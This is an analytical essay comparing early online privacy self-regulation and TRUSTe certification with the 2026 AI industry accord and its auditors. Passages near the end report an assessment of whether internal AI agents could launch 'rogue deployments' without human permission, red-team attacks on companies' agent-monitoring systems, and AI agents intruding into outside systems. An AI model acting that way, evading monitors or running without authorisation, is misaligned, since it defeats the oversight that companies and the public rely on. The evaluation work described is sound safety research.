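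In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask for a general privacy law. Chairman Robert Pitofsky and Commissioner Mozelle Thompson now agreed with Anthony. They changed their minds even though the main figures had improved since 1999, because the majority had decided that the best companies' standards would not spread to the rest of the market on their own. The proposed law would have required consumer websites to follow all four practices. An agency would have written the detailed rules, and industry programmes would have continued.

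Congress did not pass it, though financial companies came under separate privacy rules. Gellman and Dixon note that by 2010, FTC staff were again offering self-regulation as a possible alternative to legislation.

### The dissents

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the 2000 report "embarrassingly flawed". Swindle's best point was that the majority had compared its 20% with Culnan's 10% from 1999 and left the like-for-like figures to the endnotes, hiding a steep one-year rise among the busiest sites, from 22% to 57%. He could also have complained that the FTC had said in 1997 it would judge self-regulation by notice and choice, but by 2000 was emphasising all four practices.

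The codes still fall short under either correction. On notice and choice alone, 41% of the random sample passed. On all four practices, between 11% and 27% passed, depending on how the FTC scored them, so even the most lenient scoring failed nearly three-quarters of busy websites. Swindle asked when self-regulation had ever brought in every member of an industry. That is a fair question about the majority's reasoning, but a quarter is far short of every member. The FTC had contributed to this dispute by asking for "broad-based" programmes without saying what percentage would count as broad.

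Much of the dissent concerns the proposed law, not the codes. Swindle objected that the majority had not weighed costs and benefits at all, and pointed to early reports that small companies were dropping services for children because COPPA was expensive to follow. One lawyer put the cost to her clients at $60,000 to $100,000 a year. Swindle also disputed a forecast, cited by the majority, that privacy fears could cost online shops $18 billion in sales by 2002, because the forecasters had assumed that industry would do nothing and that the government would legislate. These objections are good reasons to doubt the majority's remedy, but they have little bearing on whether self-regulation had worked. If a law was unavoidable, Swindle wanted it to cover only notice.

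Thomas Leary dissented only in part. In his statement, published by the Federal Trade Commission (2000), he supported a law requiring clear notice and wanted it to cover offline businesses too. But he denied that the survey proved a market failure. It measured "inputs", the policies that companies posted, rather than their effect on consumers' confidence and behaviour. Like Singleton, he put little trust in opinion polls, since people may care less about privacy once they learn what they must give up for it. He argued that if a supermarket gives discounts in exchange for shopping data, a customer's right to choose surely does not include taking the discount and withholding the data.

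Leary's reasoning implies that nobody could say 20% was too low, because nobody knew how much privacy people wanted at the price they would have to pay for it. This is a serious objection to holding every website to the four practices. A site that sells flowers may have no good reason to build a system that lets customers inspect the records it keeps about them.

The argument depends on customers being informed, however, and the 2000 survey suggests that many were not. At 57% of the sites in the random sample, other companies tried to place cookies, small files that can track a person's browsing, on visitors' computers. Most of these cookies came from advertising networks that built profiles of consumers. Only 22% of those sites disclosed the practice, and people cannot express a preference about tracking they don't know about. Posted policies could also mislead. One company said that it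 did not sell or rent user information to anyone, then listed business partners and sponsors among those who might receive it.

This counts heavily against Swindle's suggestion that consumers "vote with your mouse" by leaving sites whose policies they disliked. It counts much less against Leary, who cited the confusing claims as a reason to standardise notices by law. He also pointed out that a buyer usually loses no more than the price of a bad purchase, whereas personal information cannot be retrieved once it has spread.

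The industry had also set its own privacy standard. In June 1998 the Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of companies and trade associations, issued guidelines covering notice, choice, security and, where feasible, access. The four practices are therefore hard to dismiss as a regulator's invention, although Leary was right that most businesses had not adopted them. The Alliance's guidelines bound only its members, and many of the surveyed companies may never have promised anything.

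The FTC's surveys mostly document a failure of coverage. After several years of official encouragement, most busy websites still had not made the promises that the codes asked of them. The low scores do not measure accountability failures, because the FTC's staff read companies' posted policies and did not test their practices. A company could get full marks while violating its entire policy, or protect its data well and score nothing if it had not posted that it did.

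### What the programmes had in common

Gellman and Dixon looked at the organisations behind the codes instead of the websites. In their 2011 review they list features that were typical of the industry programmes:

- Industry groups wrote the rules in secret, usually without input from outsiders.
- Their governing boards typically had no members from outside the industry.
- The rules covered only a fraction of an industry and left many companies and practices untouched.
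- The groups had little power to enforce their own rules.
- Members could usually leave whenever they wanted.
- Money was short, and in some cases industry support dried up quickly.

They add that most of the groups were based in Washington, near the potential regulators, and promoted themselves loudly despite covering little.

The list should be read with caution. Gellman is a privacy consultant and Dixon runs the World Privacy Forum, so both came to the subject as privacy advocates, and they chose which programmes to review. They say that the programmes had "some or most" of these features but do not score each programme against the list. They also do not compare the failures with codes that lasted, which may also have had tight budgets and boards full of insiders, so it is impossible to tell which features caused the failures.

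Gellman and Dixon did not review the Direct Marketing Association's "Privacy Promise", which might have complicated their findings. The association made the promise a condition of membership in July 1999. Swindle reported that more than 2,000 companies signed up and fewer than 1% of members refused, but he gave no figures on whether the signers kept the promise. Gellman and Dixon say that outsiders can find it difficult or impossible to assess what happens inside trade associations. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving such programmes out, but the omission means that their sample leans towards groups that failed in public.

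The FTC's reports support the list's points about enforcement and coverage, and they carry extra weight because the agency still favoured self-regulation when it wrote the first two. Landesberg and colleagues found in 1998 that only one set of industry guidelines made compliance a condition of continued membership. They described most of the others as "merely exhortatory". A year later, Landesberg and Mazzarella reported that the Online Privacy Alliance, whose guidelines the leading seal programmes used as a model, neither monitored nor penalised its members. On coverage, only 8% of the sites in the 2000 random sample displayed a privacy seal. The points about secrecy, boards and money depend much more on Gellman and Dixon's own research.

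Partial coverage is the codes' best-documented weakness, but it probably matters least for frontier AI. The FTC drew its 2000 sample from a list of 5,672 busy websites, and a code's sponsors had to recruit the companies behind them one at a time. The September 2026 accord needed only six signatures to cover the leading American developers, though it leaves out the Chinese ones. The codes' weak enforcement is a closer parallel, since the accord is also weakly enforced.

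## Do promises last when the threat of regulation fades?

If companies write a code to avoid a law, they have less reason to keep funding it once the law looks unlikely. The early privacy groups mostly fit this pattern. Four of them started between 1997 and 2000, while the FTC was deciding its position on legislation. By the end of 2002, two had closed, one had become inactive, and one had shrunk from twelve members to two.

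### Four groups and the regulators' attention

Most of the dates in the right-hand column come from Gellman and Dixon.

| Year | Regulators and Congress | The groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | FTC holds a privacy workshop | Individual Reference Services Group forms |
| 1998 | FTC publishes its first survey; Congress passes COPPA | Online Privacy Alliance forms |
| 1999 | FTC holds a workshop on online profiling | Network Advertising Initiative forms |
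| 2000 | FTC asks for a general privacy law (May) | Privacy Leadership Initiative forms (June) |
| 2001 | New FTC chairman declines to back such a law (October) | Reference services group closes (September); last news from the Alliance (November) |
| 2002 | Congress has still passed no general law | Leadership Initiative winds down; advertising initiative has two members |
| 2007–08 | FTC returns to online advertising | Advertising initiative gains members and rewrites its rules |

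The Individual Reference Services Group had fourteen data sellers as members, including Equifax, Experian and Lexis-Nexis. They agreed to limit their use of non-public information and to supply it only to companies that followed the same principles. This gave the group's code more leverage than most, because a company that refused to follow the principles could lose its suppliers. The FTC was impressed enough to recommend that Congress let the group prove itself, although people still had no way to check the public records that members held about them. The group promised to revisit that problem in eighteen months. It also required yearly compliance reviews with public summaries, but Gellman and Dixon found no reports on its website.

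When the group closed, its lawyer explained that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law, now regulated the information. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive, because the members were not financial institutions and the act was almost two years old. They are probably too harsh. The credit bureaus among the members got much of their identifying data from banks, and the group had sued the FTC over its privacy rule under the act and lost in federal court in the spring of 2001. Companies had to comply from that July, two months before the group closed. Gellman and Dixon also cite reports from the time that members no longer felt threatened and did not want to pay for an expensive organisation. Both explanations may be true, but under the first, a law replaced at least part of the code, rather than the code collapsing because no law was coming.

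Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, set up the Online Privacy Alliance with more than 60 companies and trade associations. Industry representatives cited its guidelines to the FTC as proof that self-regulation was under way. The Alliance stopped posting news of its own after November 2001 but never announced that it was closing. By 2011, its website listed about 30 members, including a company that no longer existed.

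IBM, Ford, AT&T and other large companies founded the Privacy Leadership Initiative within weeks of the FTC's request for a law. It was more of a publicity campaign than a code. The founders planned a set of model practices, but the largest sum they announced, $30 million to $40 million, was for showing consumers how to protect their own privacy with technology. They described the work as a multi-year effort, but by the middle of 2002 they were handing the website over to BBBOnline. By 2008 the web address hosted content unrelated to privacy, including a page on whether microwave popcorn causes lung disease.

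The Network Advertising Initiative's twelve founding companies drew up 21 pages of standards with the FTC's support. The main standard let people opt out of targeted advertising by storing a cookie on their computer. Membership fell to two and stayed there for two years. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone carried out the audits the standards required, and public reporting on complaints shrank until it stopped in 2006. In 2007, when the FTC scheduled a public meeting on behavioural advertising, several companies joined or announced they would. A year later the initiative published new draft principles and, for the first time, asked the public to comment.

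Gellman and Dixon's account is weakened by not measuring the regulatory threat separately from the groups. They infer from the Alliance's silence that the threat had disappeared, which assumes what they are trying to show. There is some independent evidence that the threat faded. Timothy Muris, who became FTC chairman in June 2001, said in October that it was too early for a general online privacy law, reversing the position the agency had taken seventeen months earlier. The reference services group had closed a few weeks before he spoke, so if its members were reacting to a weaker threat, they had inferred it from the change of administration rather than from a change of policy.

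### Why a company joins a code and why it leaves

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this behaviour as a contest between companies and the people who would gain from a law. Those people must spend money and effort to organise before they can get one. The companies move first, and they can use pre-emptive self-regulation, restraining themselves just enough that lobbying no longer seems worth the trouble.

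As an invented example, suppose a law would cost a company 100, and the company thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress will pass it. The expected cost is 40. If the company joins a voluntary code that costs 10 to follow and cuts the chance of a law to 15%, it expects to pay 10 + 15 = 25, which is 15 less than without the code.

A few years later politicians have lost interest, and the chance of a law is 5% even without a code. A company outside the code now expects to pay 5. A company inside it pays at least 10, even if the code removes the remaining risk entirely, so it should leave. In general, joining pays only if:

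cost of the code < (fall in the chance of a law) × (cost of the law)

With these numbers, no company should join once the chance of a law without the code is below 10%.

The relevant threat is the chance of a law without the code. If a law is unlikely only because the code is working, members should stay, because abandoning the code will bring the threat back. The model predicts that promises will decay when the threat fades for some other reason, such as an election or a war. It also predicts that cheap promises will outlast expensive ones. For example, a promise that costs 1 is still worth keeping at a 5% threat if it removes even a third of the risk.

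A company also has to consider what its rivals will do. Suppose a code has twelve members, and one departure would raise the chance of a law from 15% to 17%. A company that leaves loses 2 and saves 10, so it leaves, and the others can reason the same way. The code can therefore collapse even though the industry as a whole still benefits from it. If there are only six members, all of them famous, one departure might raise the chance to 30%. A company would then lose 15 to save 10, so it stays. Frontier AI developers are much closer to the second case than the advertising networks were, which is a reason to expect their promises to hold better under the same threat.

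Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their model on American factories' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases. This is encouraging for self-regulation, but factories had to report their emissions publicly, so they could not easily reduce the threat without polluting less. Websites could reduce it without protecting privacy any better, by joining a group that politicians had heard of. Outsiders can see whether an AI developer has signed an accord much more easily than they can see how thoroughly it tests its models, so AI safety resembles privacy more than pollution in this respect.

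### Did markets or technology end the groups?

The internet boom collapsed at about the same time as the threat of a privacy law. According to the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, American online advertising revenue fell from about $8 billion in 2000 to $6 billion in 2002. An advertising network that goes out of business leaves its trade group without deciding anything about privacy, and one that is struggling will look for fees to cut. Gellman and Dixon do not say how many of the ten companies that left the advertising initiative were still in business.

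Online advertising passed its old peak in 2004, so if money had been the only obstacle, the networks should have returned as full members around then. Instead, the initiative attracted companies by creating an associate membership that did not require full compliance, and by 2006 associates outnumbered regular members. The companies that joined in 2007 did so as the FTC's meeting approached. A better market may have brought companies back to the group, but they seem to have taken its rules seriously again only when the FTC was paying attention again. Regulatory pressure is hard to separate from commercial motives here, since the FTC was responding to the growth of targeted advertising, which also gave the networks a commercial reason to worry about public distrust.

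The market explanation fits the other groups less well. IBM, Ford and AT&T survived the crash and could easily have afforded the Privacy Leadership Initiative, although an advertising campaign is an obvious thing to cut in a recession. The reference services group's members were established data companies and credit bureaus, not start-ups that depended on investors' money.

Changes in technology explain why the advertising code stopped protecting people, but not why ten companies left within about two years of writing it. Gellman and Dixon describe tracking methods, such as files stored by the Flash video player, that got around the opt-out cookie. As the code covered less of what companies did, it became easier to follow, which should have made members more willing to stay.

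The regulatory threat alone does not seem to explain BBBOnline, which accepted new companies until 2007, long after the FTC had dropped its request for a law. Members could show customers a seal, which gave them a reason to belong that did not depend on the threat. Among the other programs, the fading threat is a good explanation for the advertising initiative, a plausible one for the Alliance and the Leadership Initiative, and a doubtful one for the reference services group.

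### The threat to AI developers since 2023

When the first seven companies made their White House commitments in July 2023, President Biden's staff were already drafting an executive order on AI, which he signed that October. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In December 2025, he signed an order on overriding state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats that order as the background to his later policy.

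The threat of federal regulation was thus very weak throughout 2025, even as some states and the European Union moved towards binding rules. The model predicts that companies would start to drop burdensome promises when the threat is this weak. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause fits that prediction, though competition between developers could explain it just as well.

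Washington's attitude changed when Anthropic developed Mythos, a model exceptionally good at hacking. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that officials spent weeks negotiating an order under which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Kevin Hassett, a Trump economic adviser, even suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported the voluntary version.

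Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Kahn reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Sacks worried that voluntary tests would turn into licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make them compulsory.

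The draft contained a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that voluntary measures were the most the administration would support in AI policy. If they were right, the threat of regulation had almost vanished, since a president who will not sign a voluntary scheme can hardly threaten companies with a compulsory one.

But Trump signed the order twelve days later, on 2 June, after aides had cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and changed little else, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pressed for it, as had executives at several of the largest AI companies, who told the administration that it could not put off a policy forever while models grew more powerful. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation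 and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access, and the signed order kept the clause against licensing.

This episode does not fit the simple model, in which companies share an interest in avoiding a law. Anthropic and OpenAI supported a scheme that Musk and Zuckerberg, who also run AI developers, tried to stop. A company that already tests its models thoroughly loses little from a rule that everyone must test, and may gain if the rule slows its rivals. Contrary to the simple model, some AI developers may therefore keep their promises, or even ask for a law, when none is coming.

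In August the companies accepted a framework for carrying out the order, but the administration kept the framework secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that determine which models the framework covers. It appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download. Meanwhile, members of both parties in Congress backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian control.

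Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had got into outside organisations' systems. The Straits Times reported a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. With congressional elections due on 3 November, the companies had good reason to think the next Congress might be less friendly.

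### The September 2026 accord

Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the May order, came up with the voluntary accord that followed, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to the other executives. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

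Sources give the same agreement two titles. Mascellino and Stan call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while Duball and Londoño call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on the day of the signing he ordered federal agencies to use it. The text fills one page, with the signatures on a second.

Mascellino gives some detail on the four broad layers of control. The internal controls must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies must also ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. The board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company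 fixes any problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and committed themselves to all four layers whether or not these ever become law.

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump signed too. According to Stan, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed. Both companies build their own AI models, so the accord does not cover the whole American industry.

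It set no penalties and, at first, no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of appointing about ten people to oversee it. Amodei was more cautious. The Associated Press reported that he told reporters the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

Zuckerberg's part in both episodes makes the accord look like a clear case of pre-emption. A company that wants to avoid government testing has reason to offer a milder alternative when public pressure rises. The offer also added little cost, since the Associated Press notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. In the terms of the example, the additional cost was perhaps 2 instead of 10, which is low enough that signing makes sense even if a law is unlikely.

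This reading has two difficulties. First, Amodei had been calling publicly for the industry to slow down, so at least one signer wanted more than the accord required. Second, Trump, who hosted the lunch, had said earlier that day that he would "never stifle" the technology, so the companies could only have been pre-empting Congress, the states or a future president. A company worried about safety and a company worried about legislation would both have signed this text, so we cannot tell from the signatures which motive was stronger. The companies' behaviour after the pressure drops will be better evidence.

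### Deadlines and a second set of promises

The administration followed up in October by creating a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI developers to report incidents.

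In early December the task force and the six signers agreed on dates, which the White House then published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have set minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

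The dates are an improvement because outsiders can tell on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor, whereas nobody could have said when a company was late in adopting "robust" controls. But a company can meet most of the deadlines with an appointment, a document or an announcement, and none of the deadlines measures whether a model is safer. Auditors hired by the companies also may not be independent. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

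Meanwhile, Microsoft and several of the companies in the White House accord signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in Britain. They came out of a gathering at Dumfries House in Scotland, to which King Charles III had invited AI companies and others two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that organises conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles. The signers promised models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", continued human control, and respect for fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

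Although a British monarch does not make policy, these promises are weak evidence that companies make commitments without any threat. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for international action on AI only days before, and the principles are general enough to require almost nothing of a company. The weak requirements also make Microsoft's signature interesting, because the company had declined to sign the White House accord, which was vague about many things but did require an outside auditor.

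The first American deadlines fall just as the threat of regulation is growing. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Anthropic, OpenAI and Bill Gates have published ideas for AI legislation, and Gates wants a standalone regulator. Trump still opposes a federal law and could veto one, so companies may not expect it soon, but few of them will want to be the first to break a public promise while legislators are writing bills. The model therefore predicts that the six companies will meet the December and January deadlines. If several miss them, either the threat is less credible than it looks or the companies do not believe that a missed deadline would increase it. If they all comply, that will be only weak evidence that the accord will last, because the advertising networks also had a full membership and detailed standards while the FTC was paying attention.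 If the companies renew their auditors' contracts after Congress has moved on to other issues, that will be stronger evidence.

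## Do outside certifiers and auditors hold companies to their word?

Outside certifiers also checked privacy promises in the 1990s, and the best known of them did the job badly. TRUSTe, which began certifying websites in 1997, told the public that it reviewed every company carrying its seal every year. Between 2006 and 2013 it skipped more than 1,000 of those reviews. The companies it certified chose and paid it, and the signers of the September 2026 accord will likewise hire their own auditors.

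### How a privacy seal worked

A privacy seal was a small logo on a website, showing that an outside organisation vouched for how the site handled personal data. The site applied, paid an annual fee and changed its privacy policy if the certifier asked. Clicking TRUSTe's seal opened a TRUSTe page confirming that the seal was genuine. The FTC's complaint against TRUSTe, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), lists the company's checks: scanning software, interviews with the client, documents and hands-on tests of the site. Yearly reviews mattered because a site could change owners or start tracking its visitors for advertisers.

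In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School compared TRUSTe with its main rival, BBBOnLine. Their fees were similar, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, but BBBOnLine required more. A company had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on its privacy policy and practices. TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. In its early days it reportedly required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said.

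TRUSTe could withdraw its seal from a company that broke the rules, but Edelman found only two revocations in its first ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In a reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes first. Both accounts can be true if TRUSTe was fairly strict with applicants and lenient with members.

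The two sides also disagree about Gratis Internet, a company that TRUSTe investigated in 2004 and cleared. New York's attorney general later sued the company for selling the personal details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own privacy policy. TRUSTe points out that it had publicly expelled the company before the lawsuit. The expulsion was better than nothing, but TRUSTe's earlier investigation should have caught the problem.

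In 2000, according to Gellman and Dixon, a company that was the subject of a complaint pressured BBBOnLine into withdrawing its decision and issuing a more favourable one.

### The case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 TRUSTe agreed to settle the FTC's charges. The agency had objected to the missed reviews and to TRUSTe continuing to certify clients whose privacy policies called it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. This was about $200 for each missed review, a small fraction of what a large client could pay for a year's certification.

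In TRUSTe's defence, its chief executive told Bailey (2014), in *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*, that the missed reviews involved clients on multi-year contracts, most of whom it had reviewed every other year. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the company also said it had missed less than 10% of its reviews. The FTC did not allege that the unreviewed companies had mistreated anyone's data. The contracts are a weak defence, though. A client in the middle of a multi-year contract had no renewal to negotiate, so TRUSTe may have skipped the reviews that brought in no money.

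Accountability did not fail completely, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) eventually penalized TRUSTe, but the penalty came eight years after the lapses began. The FTC had a case because TRUSTe had promised annual reviews in writing. A promise of "regular" reviews would have been much harder to enforce. The FTC also made TRUSTe report in more detail on its certification of children's sites and warned that each future violation of the order could cost up to $16,000. In 2017 TRUSTe settled with New York's attorney general over allegations that, for 32 customers, it had failed to scan most or all of their children's pages for third-party tracking software, according to the law firm Hunton (2017).

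### Edelman's test of the seals

Edelman wanted to know whether a site with a seal was safer than one without. He took safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites and tested them. It gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. It used a separate virtual computer to install each program a site offered, then scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman matched the ratings with the certifiers' membership lists for about half a million of the most popular sites.

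| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 54 of every 1,000 sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with about 25 of every 1,000 sites without it. Most certified sites were fine, but a visitor who knew these figures would have treated the seal as a mild warning.

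A seal is good news only if honest sites are more likely to have one than dishonest sites:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

Untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal. About 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy sites had it, compared with about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer appeals most to the people its maker least wants, and the maker cannot tell them from everyone else. Bad drivers, for example, have more reason than good ones to buy generous car insurance. A famous shop gains little from a privacy seal because its customers already trust it. An unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses may gain a lot, because the seal will persuade some people to sign up who would otherwise have left. If both pay the same fee and the check is easy to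 pass, the dishonest site has more reason to buy the seal. A strict check would deter it, because it would have to give up the practice that makes it money.

The certifier has a reason to keep the check easy to pass. Edelman (2006) noted that it earns a fee for each certificate and nothing when it rejects an applicant.

People may be slow to stop believing such a seal. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies that preferred private certification to FTC rules, and later applicants could benefit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. Edelman found that none of the 28 sites on TRUSTe's list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because he had no old ratings and applied recent ones to the old lists. A dishonest site from 1998 might have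 disappeared before SiteAdvisor could test it.

### Objections to the study

SiteAdvisor's ratings did not measure whether sites obeyed TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send users hundreds of emails a week if it disclosed the practice. Edelman replied that users take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, so the ratings measure what users care about. That is reasonable if the question is whether the seal misled people, but the study cannot show how many members broke TRUSTe's rules. TRUSTe argued that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

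Only large errors in the ratings would reverse the result. For certified sites to match the 2.5% rate, SiteAdvisor would have to have been wrong about 27 of the 50 it rated as bad, while its ratings of uncertified sites held up. TRUSTe did find one error in the data, in its own membership list. It said that FunWebProducts, one of four sites Edelman had named publicly, had never had a seal and was listed by mistake. Removing it lowers the rate for certified sites from 5.4% to 5.3%. Of the other three, two had left the programme and one was still certified. A comment posted on TRUSTe's behalf credited Edelman with the departures, so an outsider using automated data had found problems that the paid certifier had missed.

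A more serious problem is that sites that sought certification tended to have forms and downloads, which gave SiteAdvisor more to test and so more ways to fail them. When Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads, the link between TRUSTe's seal and untrustworthiness weakened but remained statistically significant at the 5% level. The gap between comparable sites is therefore probably smaller than "twice as likely" suggests.

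The study also does not show that TRUSTe made any website worse. TRUSTe could have improved every applicant, as it claimed, and still have certified a group that was worse than average because the applicants started out worse.

Edelman thought BBBOnLine's stricter checks explained its better figures, and they may have, but the evidence is weak. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. At the general rate, about seven would have been, and a result as low as three would occur by chance about one time in fourteen. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate suggests the opposite, though that result is not statistically significant either. BBBOnLine had also issued only 631 certificates when he wrote, and it had a backlog of applicants. Companies that found it too demanding could go to TRUSTe, so a strict certifier could not raise the standard of the whole market.

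### Access that a company can withdraw

Some outside checkers depend on a company for access rather than fees. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who did not work for the company but needed those accounts for their research. Facebook could therefore disrupt their work without refuting their findings or persuading them to soften their criticism.

TRUSTe could have sent a client an unwelcome report and lost only that client's fee, but a researcher who loses access to the only platform with the data loses the whole project. That risk can affect the research long before a company cuts off anyone's access. Researchers who hope to be let back in next year have a reason to soften their criticism or leave it out, and outsiders rarely learn what was omitted.

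### What AI assessors may see and publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, has largely solved the problem of fees. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing on their models, according to METR's description of its funding. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI developers. It can afford to because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

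METR needs the companies' permission to examine their systems. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside their companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that such agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" but could not make one very hard to shut down.

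The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements, but they could remove confidential details. Until a company approved its own information for release, it could also have left the pilot without the public finding out, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

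That candour is unusual, and METR has published bad news about named companies despite the restrictions. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR published similar results for OpenAI, from an exercise with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR also reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports. For the February 2026 report, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review and told readers to refer to the original, which covered the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

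These are real checks, but a company usually wants to know about flaws in its own security. Its relationship with an outside auditor would face a much harder test if a finding meant delaying a profitable model.

### Auditors under the September 2026 accord

The accord's auditors may have less independence than METR. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would keep the promise. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of the auditors' work.

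Desai is an interested party because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and rules that favour accredited assessors would probably bring it business. That is a reason to be sceptical of her preference for accreditation, which might also shut out small research groups that understand the models better than an accounting firm does. Her main criticism does not depend on her motives, because anyone can check what a one-page accord leaves out.

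It is also unclear what standard the auditors will apply. Under the deadlines Stan reported, the companies must hire auditors a month before the companies must have minimum standards for their safety controls. Those standards are internal, so each company can write its own. An auditor may therefore be able to confirm only that a company follows its own document, much as the early TRUSTe seal confirmed that a website had a privacy policy. Desai mentions a new joint service from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC that combines a security examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. Such tests could become part of a common standard, but someone would still have to decide how much risk from a frontier model is too much.

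Adverse selection is a smaller worry here because all six signers have promised to hire an auditor, so having one does not single out the companies with the most to hide. The larger worry is that they will shop around for a lenient auditor. TRUSTe had more than 1,500 sites on its list and could have survived losing a few, whereas a specialist in frontier AI might have only one or two clients as large as these companies.

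### The OpenAI dismissals

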